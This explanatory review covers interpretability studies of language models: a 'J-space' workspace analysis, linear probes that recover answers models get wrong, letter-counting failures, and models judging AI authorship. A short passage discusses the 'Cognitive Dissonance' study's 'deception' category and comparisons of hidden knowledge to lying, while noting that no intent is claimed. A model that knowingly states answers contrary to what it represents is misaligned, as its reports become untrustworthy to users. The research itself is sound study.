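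Because the effects are close to all or nothing, the small sample matters less than what the swap changes. The J-lens finds directions that make the model output a word, so adding "French" should make it output "French". "Bonjour" is better evidence, unless the vector for "French" also contains some "Bonjour". Gurnee and colleagues tested that possibility on other prompts, such as "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". Swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. If the vector for "ant" worked only because it contained some "6", this swap should take effect in the same layers as swapping "8" for "6" directly, but it took effect about 17 percent earlier in the network.

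There is weaker evidence that the model doesn't use the word "Spanish" when it continues the passage. The swap didn't change the hidden states at the passage's own words, so the model could still attend to the Spanish text while writing. The model may also represent the language in several forms, any of which is enough to continue the passage. Changing one of them would then have no effect even if the model normally uses it, just as overwriting one of two copies of the borrower's name doesn't change the answer about the drill.

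The test with the inserted sentence is even weaker. According to Gurnee and colleagues, the swap makes the representation of the surrounding language match the inserted French. But it exchanges the amounts of Spanish and French without erasing either. If the original hidden states represent a Spanish passage with some French in it, the swapped states represent a French passage with some Spanish in it, and "yes" is correct for both.

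### Counting characters in a line

A second experiment concerns information that the model uses without having a word for it in the J-space at all. Many texts break their lines at a fixed width, and to continue one properly, a model has to keep track of how many characters each line contains. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model eleven such passages with three different tasks. For one passage, the results were:

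| Task | Numbers in the J-lens | Response | After swapping the forties for the sixties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the text | None | Breaks the line at about the right place | No change |
| Give the line's length | At 20 positions | "46" | "65" |
| Give the first letter of that number | At more than 20 positions | "F" | "S" |

The other passages gave similar results, and the model did all three tasks correctly on nearly every trial. The last task is the most informative because the model never writes a number, yet numbers appear in its J-lens more often than when it has to state one. The swap then changes the letter to the one for "sixty".

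This time the researchers applied the swap at every position, which answers one of the objections to the language experiment. But the unchanged line breaks add little evidence beyond the finding that no numbers appeared in the J-lens. When a hidden state contains very little of either vector, swapping their amounts barely changes it. The conclusion therefore depends on how well the J-lens can detect numbers.

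Another experiment by Gurnee and colleagues gives some reason for doubt. They swapped the subjects of simple factual questions, for example replacing France with China in questions about a country's capital, language and continent. At normal strength, 42 of 48 swaps between countries produced the answer for the new subject, but none of the 48 swaps between number words did. Either the model computes with small numbers outside the J-space, or it represents them in a form that doesn't match the J-lens vectors for number words. The same could be true of line lengths when the model only has to break a line.

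Even so, the comparison between tasks is valid. The J-lens detects the line length when the model has to report it, and changing the number changes the report. When the model only continues the text, the length still guides its output but isn't represented in the form the model uses to report it. Gurnee and colleagues also asked Claude Opus 4.5 in several ways to track line lengths silently, and the share of top-ranked numbers that matched the true length ranged from 14% to 56% depending on the wording.

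### A question before the passage

To test the effect of a question that comes before a text, Gurnee and colleagues asked a model either for the next word or for a property of the text that a good prediction depends on, then gave it the same text. In one example, the next word had to be an adjective. When asked for the word, the model answered "unacceptable", and neither "adjective" nor its abbreviation appeared among the top J-lens words. When asked for the next word's part of speech, the model answered "adjective", and related words appeared among the top J-lens words at three positions in the passage.

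The same pattern held for verb tense, British or American spelling, formality, singular or plural, and tone. The model's predictions were consistent with the property in every case. For instance, it continued a passage in British spelling with "colour", although the name of the dialect was largely missing from the J-space. These are individual examples, but a larger experiment separates the name of a property from the property itself.

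In that experiment, the researchers told the model to imagine that a piece of JavaScript was written in Python, then had it read the code. At the code's tokens, they measured how strongly the J-lens vector for "python" was active and the output of a linear probe trained to tell Python code from other code, with the probe's J-space component removed. They did the same for tense, part of speech and capitalization, with 24 texts for each of the four properties. The instruction typically raised the J-lens measure by several standard deviations but moved the probe's output by no more than about one. Texts that really had the property moved the probe's output by three to six standard deviations.

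The opposite also occurred when a past-tense sentence raised the tense probe's output by six standard deviations, while "past" stayed far down the J-lens list. A model can therefore encode a sentence as past tense without having the word "past" ready, or have the word "python" ready while encoding the code as JavaScript.

Part of the first result may come from mentioning Python. In a related test, naming a concept in the prompt was enough to put it in the J-space on most trials, and telling the model to concentrate on it added only a little. This doesn't explain the "adjective" examples, because the question there includes the phrase "part of speech" but not the word "adjective".

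For these properties, putting the question first makes a description of the text available while the model reads, but there is little sign that it otherwise changes how the model encodes them. This may help explain why it doesn't make models read better. In the experiments with images, too, most of the change in the hidden states did not depend on which question came first.

### Suppressing the J-space

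If a model doesn't need the J-space to continue a text, it should still be able to do so when the J-space is largely removed. Gurnee and colleagues identified the ten most active J-lens vectors at each position and removed the hidden state's component along each of them, over a narrow or wide range of layers. They spared the vectors for the model's ten most likely next tokens because they wanted to disrupt its internal reasoning, not just block its answer.

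This changed next-word predictions far less in ordinary text than in questions that require two steps of reasoning, like the one about the spider. This finding supports the result for the Spanish passage, and the objection that the passage's own hidden states were left intact doesn't apply to it. The predictions that did change often depended on something the model had to infer from context, such as the topic of a clinical paper or the nationality of the botanist behind a species name. The text remained fluent but became more generic.

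The researchers then tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 14 tasks. With suppression over the widest range of layers, the results fell into three groups:

| Effect of suppression | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Almost none | Multiple-choice knowledge questions (MMLU), finding the odd one out, sentiment, judging whether a sentence is grammatical, finding answers in a passage (SQuAD) |
| Well below an intact Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model | Two-step reasoning, analogies, decoding a simple cipher, summarizing, translating, writing sonnets, trivia questions (TriviaQA) |
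| Smaller when the model writes out its steps than when it answers directly | Math word problems (GSM8K) |

The SQuAD result shows that some comprehension questions don't depend on the J-space. The model can still find and copy an answer that is a phrase in the passage, but it does much worse when it has to put the passage in new words, as in a summary or a translation.

The results don't fit the researchers' distinction between automatic and flexible processing as neatly as the researchers suggest. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for a general audience, lists recalling simple facts among the abilities that don't need the J-space. But the model did badly on TriviaQA, which consists largely of factual questions. The format of the answer may matter more than the reasoning involved. In all five tasks where performance held up, the model only had to choose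 between given options or labels, or copy part of the text, while the tasks where performance dropped required words that weren't in the prompt. Sparing the ten most likely next words doesn't protect words the model is preparing to write later. Format can't explain everything, though, because written-out solutions to math problems also contain many new words and held up better than direct answers.

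Anthropic also describes the experiment as "deleting the J-space entirely", which overstates the intervention. The researchers removed ten vectors at each position, but they estimate that about 25 are typically active. The model may have used the remaining vectors for the tasks it could still do.

### A comparison with conscious access in people

The study's title refers to a theory of consciousness that Dehaene and Naccache helped develop. According to the theory, many specialized processes in the brain run in parallel without our awareness. We become conscious of a piece of information when it enters a "global workspace" that makes it available to all of them, including those that produce speech. In their part of the commentary by Dehaene and colleagues, the two neuroscientists see the J-space as an analog of this workspace. They cite the Spanish passage, where changing the J-space affected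 what the model reported but not its routine word prediction.

They also describe differences between the model and people. A single pass through a language model has no feedback loops like those that sustain activity in the brain, and Claude has no body and no lasting memory of its conversations. Capacity seems to differ too, since people can hold only three or four items in working memory, while the model has about 25 active J-lens vectors. But these vectors often stand for related words. When Gurnee and colleagues gave the model lists of 80 unrelated words, only about six of the words read so far were in the J-space at any point, and only one or two in a single layer.

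Another test that Dehaene and Naccache suggested complicates the idea that naming something depends on the J-space. The model read sentences that only hint at something, such as one that suggests France by describing a trip with croissants, a visit to the Louvre and the ascent of an iron tower. It then had to name the country, or to name a country that the sentence does *not* describe. Across 63 such items, the researchers removed the vector for the implied concept, here "France", in either an early or a late part of the layers where the J-space is active:

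- Removing it in the early part hardly affected naming France. But when the model was supposed to avoid France, it named it about five times as often as before.
- Removing it in the late part made the model less likely to say "France" in both tasks.

Naming the country therefore depended on the J-space mainly in layers close to the output, where the J-lens increasingly shows the word the model is about to write. Using the concept to rule out an answer depended on the J-space in earlier layers. This is another reason to give "Bonjour" more weight than "French" in the language experiment.

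Dehaene and Naccache also asked whether the model needs the J-space to connect information across a gap. In a preliminary test of this, the first word of a sequence determined the last. Suppressing the J-space made the model worse at predicting the last word when other words separated it from the first, but not when the two were adjacent.

### Concepts without a token, and results from Qwen

"Spanish" is a convenient concept to test because it is a single token. The philosopher Patrick Butlin and three coauthors point out that a model may well have a concept like "sheepdog" that doesn't correspond to any one token, while "Dog", "DOG" and "dog" may be separate tokens for a single concept. The J-lens can therefore miss "sheepdog" and count "dog" several times, so a concept's absence from the J-space is only weak evidence that the model couldn't report it.

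Gurnee and colleagues built a variant of the J-lens for longer words by averaging the hidden states just before a given word would appear. They used it to replace Tchaikovsky with Beethoven, which changed the model's answer about a composer's nationality from "Russian" to "German". The J-lens vectors for the names' first tokens could not produce this change. However, the variant sometimes detects the final answer in early layers and misses the steps that lead to it.

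Butlin and his coauthors accept that some representations are unusually accessible for report and reasoning but aren't convinced that these form a single system. J-lens vectors might have wide effects only because the method selects for them, in which case several unrelated mechanisms could look like one workspace.

Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, tried to reproduce some of the findings with two junior researchers on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B. He reports in the commentary by Dehaene and colleagues that the core claims hold up, though the individual results are mixed. Telling the model to think about something had moderate success in affecting its J-space. The tests with several languages and with spelling errors worked, but those with rhymes and arithmetic failed, possibly because of experimental errors or because Qwen is a weaker model. In two-step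 factual questions, swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate concept. Nanda suspects his questions were too easy because they used pairs like France and Paris, which are already closely related inside the model. The experiments he lists don't include the Spanish passage or the line lengths, so they don't test the separation between processing a text and reporting on it.

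His group did find something new about how Qwen reads ambiguous text. Qwen's vocabulary has single tokens for some Chinese phrases, including one that means "what does it mean". These tokens appeared in the J-lens after puns, crossword clues and lines that might be poetry, and were less prominent when added text made the meaning clear. Qwen normally explained the pun in "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat", but when the researchers pushed its hidden states away from these tokens, it could miss the pun and list the health benefits of eggs instead. Nanda calls the results preliminary, and changing the hidden states this way may also disrupt the model in other ways. He suspects that models trained mainly on English have similar representations, which the J-lens can't show because no single English token expresses them.

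## Logical conclusions and letter counts that are right inside the model and wrong in the answer

Claude Sonnet 4.5 named the language of the Spanish passage correctly. Other models give a wrong answer about a text even though a probe can read the right answer from their hidden states. People often describe this as models knowing more than they say, and some compare it to lying.

### Probes that do better than answers

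Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, examined this comparison with two early models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J. They asked questions such as "Is Sting a police officer?" and compared the models' answer probabilities with those of linear probes. They sorted the disagreements into three kinds:

- Confabulation: the model gives a wrong answer a high probability, but the probe is close to undecided.
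- "Deception": both give high probabilities to opposite answers, and the probe is right. Liu and colleagues took the word from earlier work and don't claim that the models intend anything.
- Heterogeneity: the model does better on some questions and the probe on others.

"Deception" was common only on CREAK, a set of true and false claims, where the probes also made many errors. GPT-J judged 50.4% of these claims correctly, and its probe judged 71.0% correctly. On science questions, the figures were 84.1% and 88.6%, and combining the model and probe in a weighted average raised accuracy to 90.5%, so neither had all the usable information. Much of the probes' advantage came from better calibration: their probabilities more closely matched how often they were right. A badly placed decision threshold could also have produced GPT-J's 50.4% accuracy on CREAK.

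Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, avoided the threshold problem by comparing rankings. They measure a model's knowledge of a fact by

$$K=\frac{\text{pairs in which the correct answer scores higher than the wrong one}}{\text{all pairs of a correct and a wrong answer}}$$

This is essentially an AUC for a single question. The scores can come from the model's output probabilities or from a probe, and a model has hidden knowledge if the probe gives a higher $K$ than any score based on output probabilities. For example, they asked Gemma 2 9B which company makes the Volvo B58. This is a bus, but B58 is also the name of a BMW engine:

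| Answer | Correct | Probability of writing it | Probability of "True" when asked to check it | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | ≈ 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | ≈ 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | no | ≈ 0 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |
| $K$ | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

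Over about 1,700 questions, the probe's $K$ was on average 40% higher than the best $K$ from output probabilities (57% for Gemma, 48% for Mistral and 14% for Llama). For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer first even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. However, the probe had an advantage over the output probabilities because it learned from labeled answers.

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) compares 13 models on facts that come from their weights, not from a text in the prompt. From the models' behavior alone, it concludes that frontier models encode nearly all the facts tested but often fail to recall them. Thinking before answering recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that a model encoded but could not recall directly.

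### A model that always answers "yes"

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, studied the gap for texts in the prompt. They gave the 0.6-billion-parameter model Qwen3-0.6B a list of premises and a possible conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion follows. The 600 arguments cover 30 logical structures in 20 subject areas. Each has a valid conclusion and an invalid one that differs by a single edit, such as swapping "application" and "module" in a sentence about software.

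The model answered "YES" all 1,200 times, for an accuracy of 50%. It also answered "YES" to 503 further invalid conclusions. Yet a linear probe trained on 29 of the structures and tested on the remaining one reached an AUC of 0.964, averaged over all splits. Even when the invalid conclusion used the same words as the valid one in a different order, the AUC was about 0.90.

A probe still reached 0.817 with the premises removed, because many of the invalid conclusions are negated sentences that sound implausible by themselves. The 0.964 therefore overstates how much the model encodes about whether a conclusion follows. The model does encode something about this, since including the premises raised the AUC from 0.592 to 0.915 for conclusions that swap the roles of two things.

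### The answer as the sign of a margin

A token's score is $w\cdot h$, where $h$ is the final hidden state at the last position and $w$ is the token's row of the output matrix. With the rows $w_Y$ and $w_N$ for the two answers, the ratio of their probabilities is

$$\frac{P(\text{YES})}{P(\text{NO})}=\frac{e^{w_Y\cdot h}}{e^{w_N\cdot h}}=e^{m},\qquad m=(w_Y-w_N)\cdot h$$

The ratio is above 1 exactly when $m$ is positive. A model that has to choose between the two words therefore answers "YES" if the margin $m$ is positive and "NO" if it is negative. The hidden state has thousands of dimensions, but it affects the choice only through this one number, and the answer keeps only the number's sign. Each step can lose information about the conclusion but cannot add any.

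In Qwen3-0.6B, the margin had an AUC of 0.887, so most of what the probe found was still there one step before the answer. But every margin was positive, and the average was 4.6 standard deviations above zero. Villuri and colleagues raised the threshold from 0 to about 2.93, so that any margin below it counted as "NO". When they chose the threshold on 29 structures and tested it on the other, accuracy rose from 50.0% to 81.0%.

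No threshold could do much better. If the margins of valid and invalid conclusions follow normal distributions with the same spread, an AUC of 0.887 puts their averages 1.71 standard deviations apart. The best threshold is halfway between them, 0.86 standard deviations from each, and puts about 80% of the margins on the correct side. Higher accuracy requires ranking valid conclusions above invalid ones more reliably. The probe does this, and its accuracy was 89.8%.

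The correction is also harder to apply than it may seem. Choosing the threshold takes labeled examples. Setting it at the median margin works equally well without labels, but it requires having many questions and knowing that half the conclusions are valid. Someone with a single question about a contract can use neither method. A threshold chosen for one wording of the question gave only 63% to 83% accuracy with another wording.

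In a larger test, Villuri and colleagues varied the wording, the answer words and their order for five models. Across 90 combinations, accuracy fell as the average margin moved away from zero (rank correlation −0.93), while the AUC changed much less. Wording can therefore greatly affect a model's accuracy on such questions even if it has little effect on the model's ability to tell valid from invalid conclusions.

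Worked examples helped in nearly the same way as the new threshold. With four solved problems in the prompt, Qwen3-0.6B's average margin fell to almost zero and its accuracy rose to 81.9%, but its AUC rose only from 0.880 to 0.893. Letting the model reason at length raised accuracy to 90.2%, more than any threshold on the original margins could achieve, so reasoning must have improved the judgments themselves.

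Larger Qwen3 models don't have the threshold problem with this prompt:

| | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, free answer | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy, choice between "YES" and "NO" | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| Accuracy with fitted threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| AUC of the margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |

The 8B model did worse than the 4B model in free answers because 113 of its 1,200 replies contained neither of the two answer words. The smallest model leaned toward "YES" both with and without post-training, so the lean did not start with post-training.

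### Miscalibrated, concealed or absent

When a model's answers carry no information, Villuri and colleagues compare the AUC of the margin with that of a probe to find out why:

| Diagnosis | Margin | Probe | What should help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibrated | High | High | A new threshold or worked examples |
| Concealed | Near 0.5 | High | Reading the hidden states |
| Absent | Low | Low | Nothing, since there is no judgment to recover |

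"Absent" is too strong, because the information may be there in a form that a linear probe can't read. The scheme also doesn't cover a margin AUC far below 0.5, such as the 0.03 that Qwen3-4B had when it had to answer "B" for valid and "A" for invalid with the options in a particular order. An AUC that low means the ranking is reversed, which no choice of threshold can correct.

A second task rules out plausibility as a cue. An ant makes moves such as "move 3 units left" on a grid, and the model judges a statement about where it ends up. Every false position is the true endpoint of another path, so the statement alone doesn't reveal whether it is true, and a probe without the moves scored exactly 0.500. Qwen3-0.6B again answered "YES" every time. For paths of four to six moves, the AUC was 0.538 for the margin and 0.581 for the probe, so there was almost nothing to recover. For two or three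 moves, it was 0.587 for the margin and 0.704 for the probe.

Villuri and colleagues describe the result for short paths as a miniature version of the logic result, but the margin retained only 43% of the probe's advantage over guessing on short paths (0.087 of 0.204), compared with 83% in the logic task (0.387 of 0.464). The short-path result is closer to concealment than to a bad threshold, so their conclusion that most "hidden knowledge" is already in the output scores is less secure for this model when plausibility can't help. The results for Qwen3-1.7B support that conclusion better. Its margin had an AUC of 0.799 on the grid task, and a new threshold raised its accuracy from 52.5% to 70.9%.

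They also criticize earlier studies in which a model writes an answer and a probe predicts whether it is correct. When they had models write the conclusions themselves, a classifier using ten features of the visible text, such as its length and format, matched or outperformed the probes. For the 4B model under strict grading, the classifier's AUC was 0.947 and the probe's was 0.818. The models often failed by writing fragments, which are recognizable from the text alone. Grading by keywords makes the problem worse because the grades then also depend on the surface of the text. Gekhman and colleagues avoid part of the problem by ranking short answers to the same question, although the wording of an answer could still help their probe.

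### Letter counts

A language model receives tokens instead of letters, so it can count the letters in a word only if it has learned how its tokens are spelled. Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, tested Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters on prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is". The right answer was 1, 2 or 3 equally often, so guessing would score 33%, and the models barely beat that. The Qwen and Gemma models nearly always answered "1", while the Llama models gave all three answers about equally often.

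Probes at the last token of the word recovered the correct letter count more than 80% of the time in most layers. At the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer, a probe on Qwen2.5-3B stayed below 80%, so some of the information is lost between the two positions. Datta and colleagues locate a second loss in the last two layers. Using the logit lens, they found that these layers raise the probability of the wrong answer relative to the right one, which they call suppression.

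The evidence for suppression is weaker than the name suggests, because suppression was measured only on prompts that the model got wrong. On those prompts, the wrong answer must be ahead by the final layer, so its lead has to appear in some layer. If the model only starts to favor any particular number in the last layers, that lead would appear late even without suppression.

A threshold could explain why the Qwen and Gemma models always answer "1". If the last layers add the same bonus to the score of "1" for every word, the scores might rank words well by letter count once that bonus is subtracted. One fixed bonus can't explain the Llama models' answers, which vary but hardly follow the true count, although bonuses that differ between letters or prompt wordings might. Datta and colleagues report accuracies and average differences between scores, which can't settle the question. An AUC could,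 for example by measuring how often the score of "2" minus the score of "1" is higher for a word that contains the letter twice than for a word that contains it once.

The probes may benefit from shortcuts such as word length, since longer words tend to contain more copies of a letter. In the first version of the counting test in *Character Information in Language Models*, word length alone predicted the count 43.9% of the time, against 31.1% for always giving the most common answer. Testing a probe on new words, as Datta and colleagues did, does not remove this shortcut. In a version of the test without the shortcut, probes on 14 of 16 models still predicted the count better than simple features of the word did. The probes in that version beat the models' own answers by a modest 10 to 15 percentage points.

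Studies of counting whole words propose other locations for the loss. In *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, Venkatesh (2026) had models count the word "apple" in a list that repeats it ten times. Llama-3.2-1B answered 8. A probe recovered the right number almost perfectly, and Venkatesh concludes that a late layer overwrites it. But the count in these lists equals the list's length, so the probe may have detected prompt length instead. In addition, the model's top-ranked number before that layer was 12, so the layer replaced one wrong answer with another.

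*The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction* (Garcia, 2026) argues that models encode counts in directions almost perpendicular to the output rows for the digits. The digit scores would then hardly depend on the count, and no threshold could help. Retraining only these nine rows in Qwen3-8B raised its accuracy at counting things in a passage from 13.7% to 60.7% when it had to choose a digit, which shows that the final hidden state contains usable information that the original rows did not use. But the retrained model got nothing right in free generation, so the output rows can't be the only problem.

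### The wrong word from the right text

A model can miscount a word's letters even after spelling the word out. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026) give an example in which a model lists the letters of "strawberry" with a correct running count, but reports 6 or 8 r's instead of 3 when the list gets long. They call this a procedural hallucination, an error about something that the prompt fully determines.

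Their main experiments use a simpler task. The prompt sets KEY1 to "apple" and, after some filler, KEY2 to "banana". After more filler, it asks for KEY1. The filler also repeats "banana" twelve times. With about 50 possible words, guessing would be right 2% of the time. Karim and colleagues separate two kinds of error with two margins:

- The gate margin is the best score among the possible words minus the best score among all other tokens. If it is negative, the model does not answer with one of the words at all.
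- The value margin is the score of the right word minus the best score among the wrong ones. If only this margin is negative, the model answers with the wrong word.

With 256 tokens in each stretch of filler, Qwen2.5-3B was right 20.0% of the time, and 64% of its errors were wrong words. In those cases, a probe on the last layer still recovered the right word 73.9% of the time. With 512 tokens, the model was never right, and the probe's accuracy fell to 39.0%.

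A fixed threshold can't explain these errors, because the words change from prompt to prompt. A constant bonus for "banana" would not make the model prefer whichever word competes with the right one. A correction would have to be computed for each prompt, perhaps by blanking out "apple" and measuring how strongly the model then favors "banana".

To locate the loss, Karim and colleagues used activation patching. They copied internal values from runs with harmless filler, where the model was right, into runs with the repeated competitor, where it was wrong. Copying the output of certain late attention layers moved the value margin toward the right word. Copying the output of the small network in Qwen's last layer moved it away, and the researchers conclude that such networks corrupt the answer. But if output from the successful run made the answer worse, the network's own output in the failed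 run must have favored the right word more than the copied output did, so it is an unlikely cause of the failure. The attention results are better evidence, and they suggest that the last position retrieves too little about "apple" or too much about "banana".

Restating the correct assignment every 128 tokens raised Qwen2.5-3B's score from 0 to 399 out of 400 with 1,024 tokens of filler. Unlike a new threshold, restating puts another copy of the answer close to the question, so it would help whether the model had lost the word or merely failed to use it. The probe's decline with distance suggests that both happen. Restating did not help Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct recall the first of three values of the same key with 2,048 tokens of filler. The gate margin had become the problem in that case, and the model mostly stopped answering with any of the possible words.

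## Judging authorship and negated statements before and after post-training

Villuri and colleagues attribute most of the gap between probes and answers to a badly placed threshold, which does not change the ranking of a model's scores. Laubrock studied judgments in which the ranking itself is often reversed, and compared models before and after post-training to see whether post-training causes the reversal.

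The main judgment is whether a person or an AI wrote a German text. The other is whether a negated statement, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", is true. Laubrock put both to six open base models with 4 to 12 billion parameters (two sizes of Gemma 3 and one model each from Qwen3, OLMo 2, OLMo 3 and Apertus 1.5) and to their post-trained versions. The authorship texts come from three collections:

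| Collection | Human texts | AI texts |
|---|---|---|
| Chat messages, cut to 25 words | 61, by students | 239, by GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Newspaper segments | 38, by a local journalist | 65, by GPT-5.4 |
| Summaries of textbook chapters | 119, from the textbooks | 119, by ChatGPT |

### Sensitivity and criterion

Laubrock's measures come from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to separate how well a judge can tell two things apart from the judge's preference for one answer. Let $H$ be the share of AI texts that a judge calls AI (hits), and $FA$ the share of human texts that the judge calls AI (false alarms). *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the standard formulas for the sensitivity $d'$ and the criterion $c$:

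$$d'=z(H)-z(FA),\qquad c=-\tfrac{1}{2}\big(z(H)+z(FA)\big)$$

Sensitivity, $d'$, is the distance between the average scores of the AI texts and the human texts, in standard deviations. The criterion, $c$, is the position of the decision threshold relative to the midpoint between those averages, and here a positive $c$ means a bias toward "human". The function $z$ turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so that $z(0.5)=0$ and $z(0.84)\approx 1$. A judge who labels 84% of the AI texts and 50% of the human texts as AI has a $d'$ of about 1 and a $c$ of about −0.5.

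These formulas assume that the scores of both groups are equally spread out. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, found that this was not the case in any of three language models. With unequal spreads, $d'$ depends on the threshold and can even be negative for a judge whose ranking is better than chance. Laubrock avoids this problem by computing $d'$ from the AUC:

$$d'=\sqrt{2}\cdot z(\text{AUC})$$

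The factor $\sqrt{2}$ is there because the difference between two random scores has a standard deviation $\sqrt{2}$ times that of one score. A $d'$ of 1 corresponds to an AUC of 0.76. Each text's score is the log-probability of "KI" (AI) minus that of "Mensch" (human), averaged over both orders of the two options.

A bad threshold can't produce a negative $d'$, just as it can't produce an AUC below 0.5. In this invented example, two judges call a text AI if its score is above 0:

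| | Scores of AI texts | Scores of human texts | Answers | AUC | $d'$ | Correct with the best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | −1.0, −1.5, −2.5 | −1.2, −3.0, −3.5 | All "human" | 7/9 | 1.08 | 5 of 6 |
| Judge B | −1.2, −3.0, −3.5 | −1.0, −1.5, −2.5 | All "human" | 2/9 | −1.08 | 3 of 6 |

The judges give identical answers, half of which are correct. Lowering the threshold to −2.75 gives judge A five correct answers, but no threshold gives judge B more than three.

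### A pilot with commercial models

In a pilot, four commercial models judged whether the chat messages were written by AI, using five versions of the prompt. No model labeled more than 16% of the AI messages as AI-written with any version. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which had written these messages, labeled at most 7% and 14% of their own messages, respectively, as AI-written.

For the larger models, this was mostly due to where they set their decision threshold. Depending on the prompt, confidence ratings ranked the messages with an AUC of 0.69 to 0.90 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.53 to 0.73 for GPT-5.4. Only GPT-5.4-mini's ratings tended to reverse the correct order (0.20 to 0.34).

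The same two models do better on longer texts. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested 72 models on 860 documents from a collection averaging 751 words per document. GPT-5.4 correctly judged who wrote the prose 81.0% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 did so 84.4% of the time, while always answering "AI" would have been right 68% of the time. The prompt asked for evidence before the verdict, which may also have helped. Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, recognized every fully human document and 96.5% of the fully AI-generated ones.

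### Authorship in the open models

In the open models, probes separated human from AI texts well. Their median $d'$ was 1.35 for the chats, 2.66 for the newspaper segments and 3.70 for the textbook summaries, close to the maximum of 3.73 for so few texts. A classifier that uses only word frequencies did about as well or better, so the information consists largely of ordinary differences in vocabulary and style.

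The models' own answers hardly used it. These are the $d'$ values for the base model and the post-trained model with the same prompt:

| Model | Chats | Newspaper | Textbook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | −0.21 → −0.72 | 0.48 → −0.34 | 0.01 → −0.49 |
| Gemma 3 12B | −0.36 → −0.81 | −0.02 → 0.07 | 1.64 → 0.68 |
| Qwen3 8B | −0.68 → −0.80 | −0.36 → −1.01 | 0.55 → −0.02 |
| OLMo 2 7B | −0.07 → 0.28 | −0.14 → −0.45 | −0.12 → −0.44 |
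| Apertus 1.5 8B | −0.23 → −0.70 | 0.07 → −0.07 | 0.43 → −0.04 |
| OLMo 3 7B | −0.05 → −0.05 | 0.60 → 0.04 | 0.01 → 0.39 |

Post-training lowered $d'$ by 0.34 on average, with a 95% interval from 0.11 to 0.56. The base models already had little sensitivity. The average $d'$ in the table falls from 0.09 to −0.25, which corresponds to a drop in AUC from about 0.52 to 0.43. The decline depends on the wording of the prompt. It averaged 0.29 across three prompts, but only 8 of the 18 combinations of model and collection declined with all three. The decline was rarely visible in the models' answers, because in 23 of the 36 conditions the model gave the same answer to more than 95% of the texts.

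Other researchers can't check these results on the same texts because the texts are confidential, under copyright or not cleared for publication. The newspaper segments come from only 14 articles. Larger models may also behave differently, since Desai and colleagues found a correlation of 0.94 between a model's general ability and its accuracy at detecting AI text across 61 models.

A model may rank texts the wrong way round because it relies on the wrong signs of AI writing. On the chats, most post-trained models treated long words, adjectives and nouns as signs of AI. But the students' messages contained more of these, while the AI messages used more verbs and adverbs. Laubrock suspects that the models rely on an outdated stereotype of AI writing as formal and impersonal. This would fit another finding, that the signs of AI differ between the collections. In the Gemma 3 models, a probe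 trained on the newspaper segments ranked the chats the wrong way round, with a median $d'$ of −0.46. A model that uses the same signs for every text can therefore be right about news and wrong about chats without reversing the signal in its hidden states.

Labeled examples in the prompt corrected part of the error. With 16 examples, sensitivity on the chats rose reliably in 8 of 11 conditions, but the post-trained models were still less sensitive than their base models in all five comparisons. For Gemma 3 4B, $d'$ on the chats with 16 examples was 0.48 before post-training and −0.27 after it.

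Post-training also changed how strongly the models respond to a stated base rate. Laubrock told the models that either 20% or 80% of the texts were by an AI. Going from 20% to 80% changes the prior odds from 1:4 to 4:1, a factor of 16, so an ideal judge would raise the log-odds of "AI" by $\ln 16 = 2.77$ for every text. The base models moved by 6% to 51% of that amount, and five of the six post-trained models moved by 132% to 394%. The stated base rate mainly affected the criterion, as it should, and changed $d'$ by only 0.14 on average. Post-trained models also give more extreme log-odds overall, which explains part of their larger shifts.

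### Negated statements

The negated statements are public and come in 748 pairs of one true and one false statement. Here post-training had the opposite effect:

| Model | Answers before post-training | Answers after |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.5 8B | −0.88 | 4.54 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | 3.46 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.80 | 3.10 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.97 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 4.54 | 3.80 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 | 4.54 |

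Probes reached the maximum of 4.54 in all six base models. The Gemma 3 values before post-training are less reliable because these models assigned less than a third of their probability to the words "True" and "False".

Laubrock concludes that the base models had already combined each fact with the negation, and that several of them failed to use the result. The probes can't establish this because every statement in the set is negated. A probe can get a perfect score by detecting whether the city and the country belong together and predicting "false" when they do, even if the model doesn't represent whether the negated statement is true.

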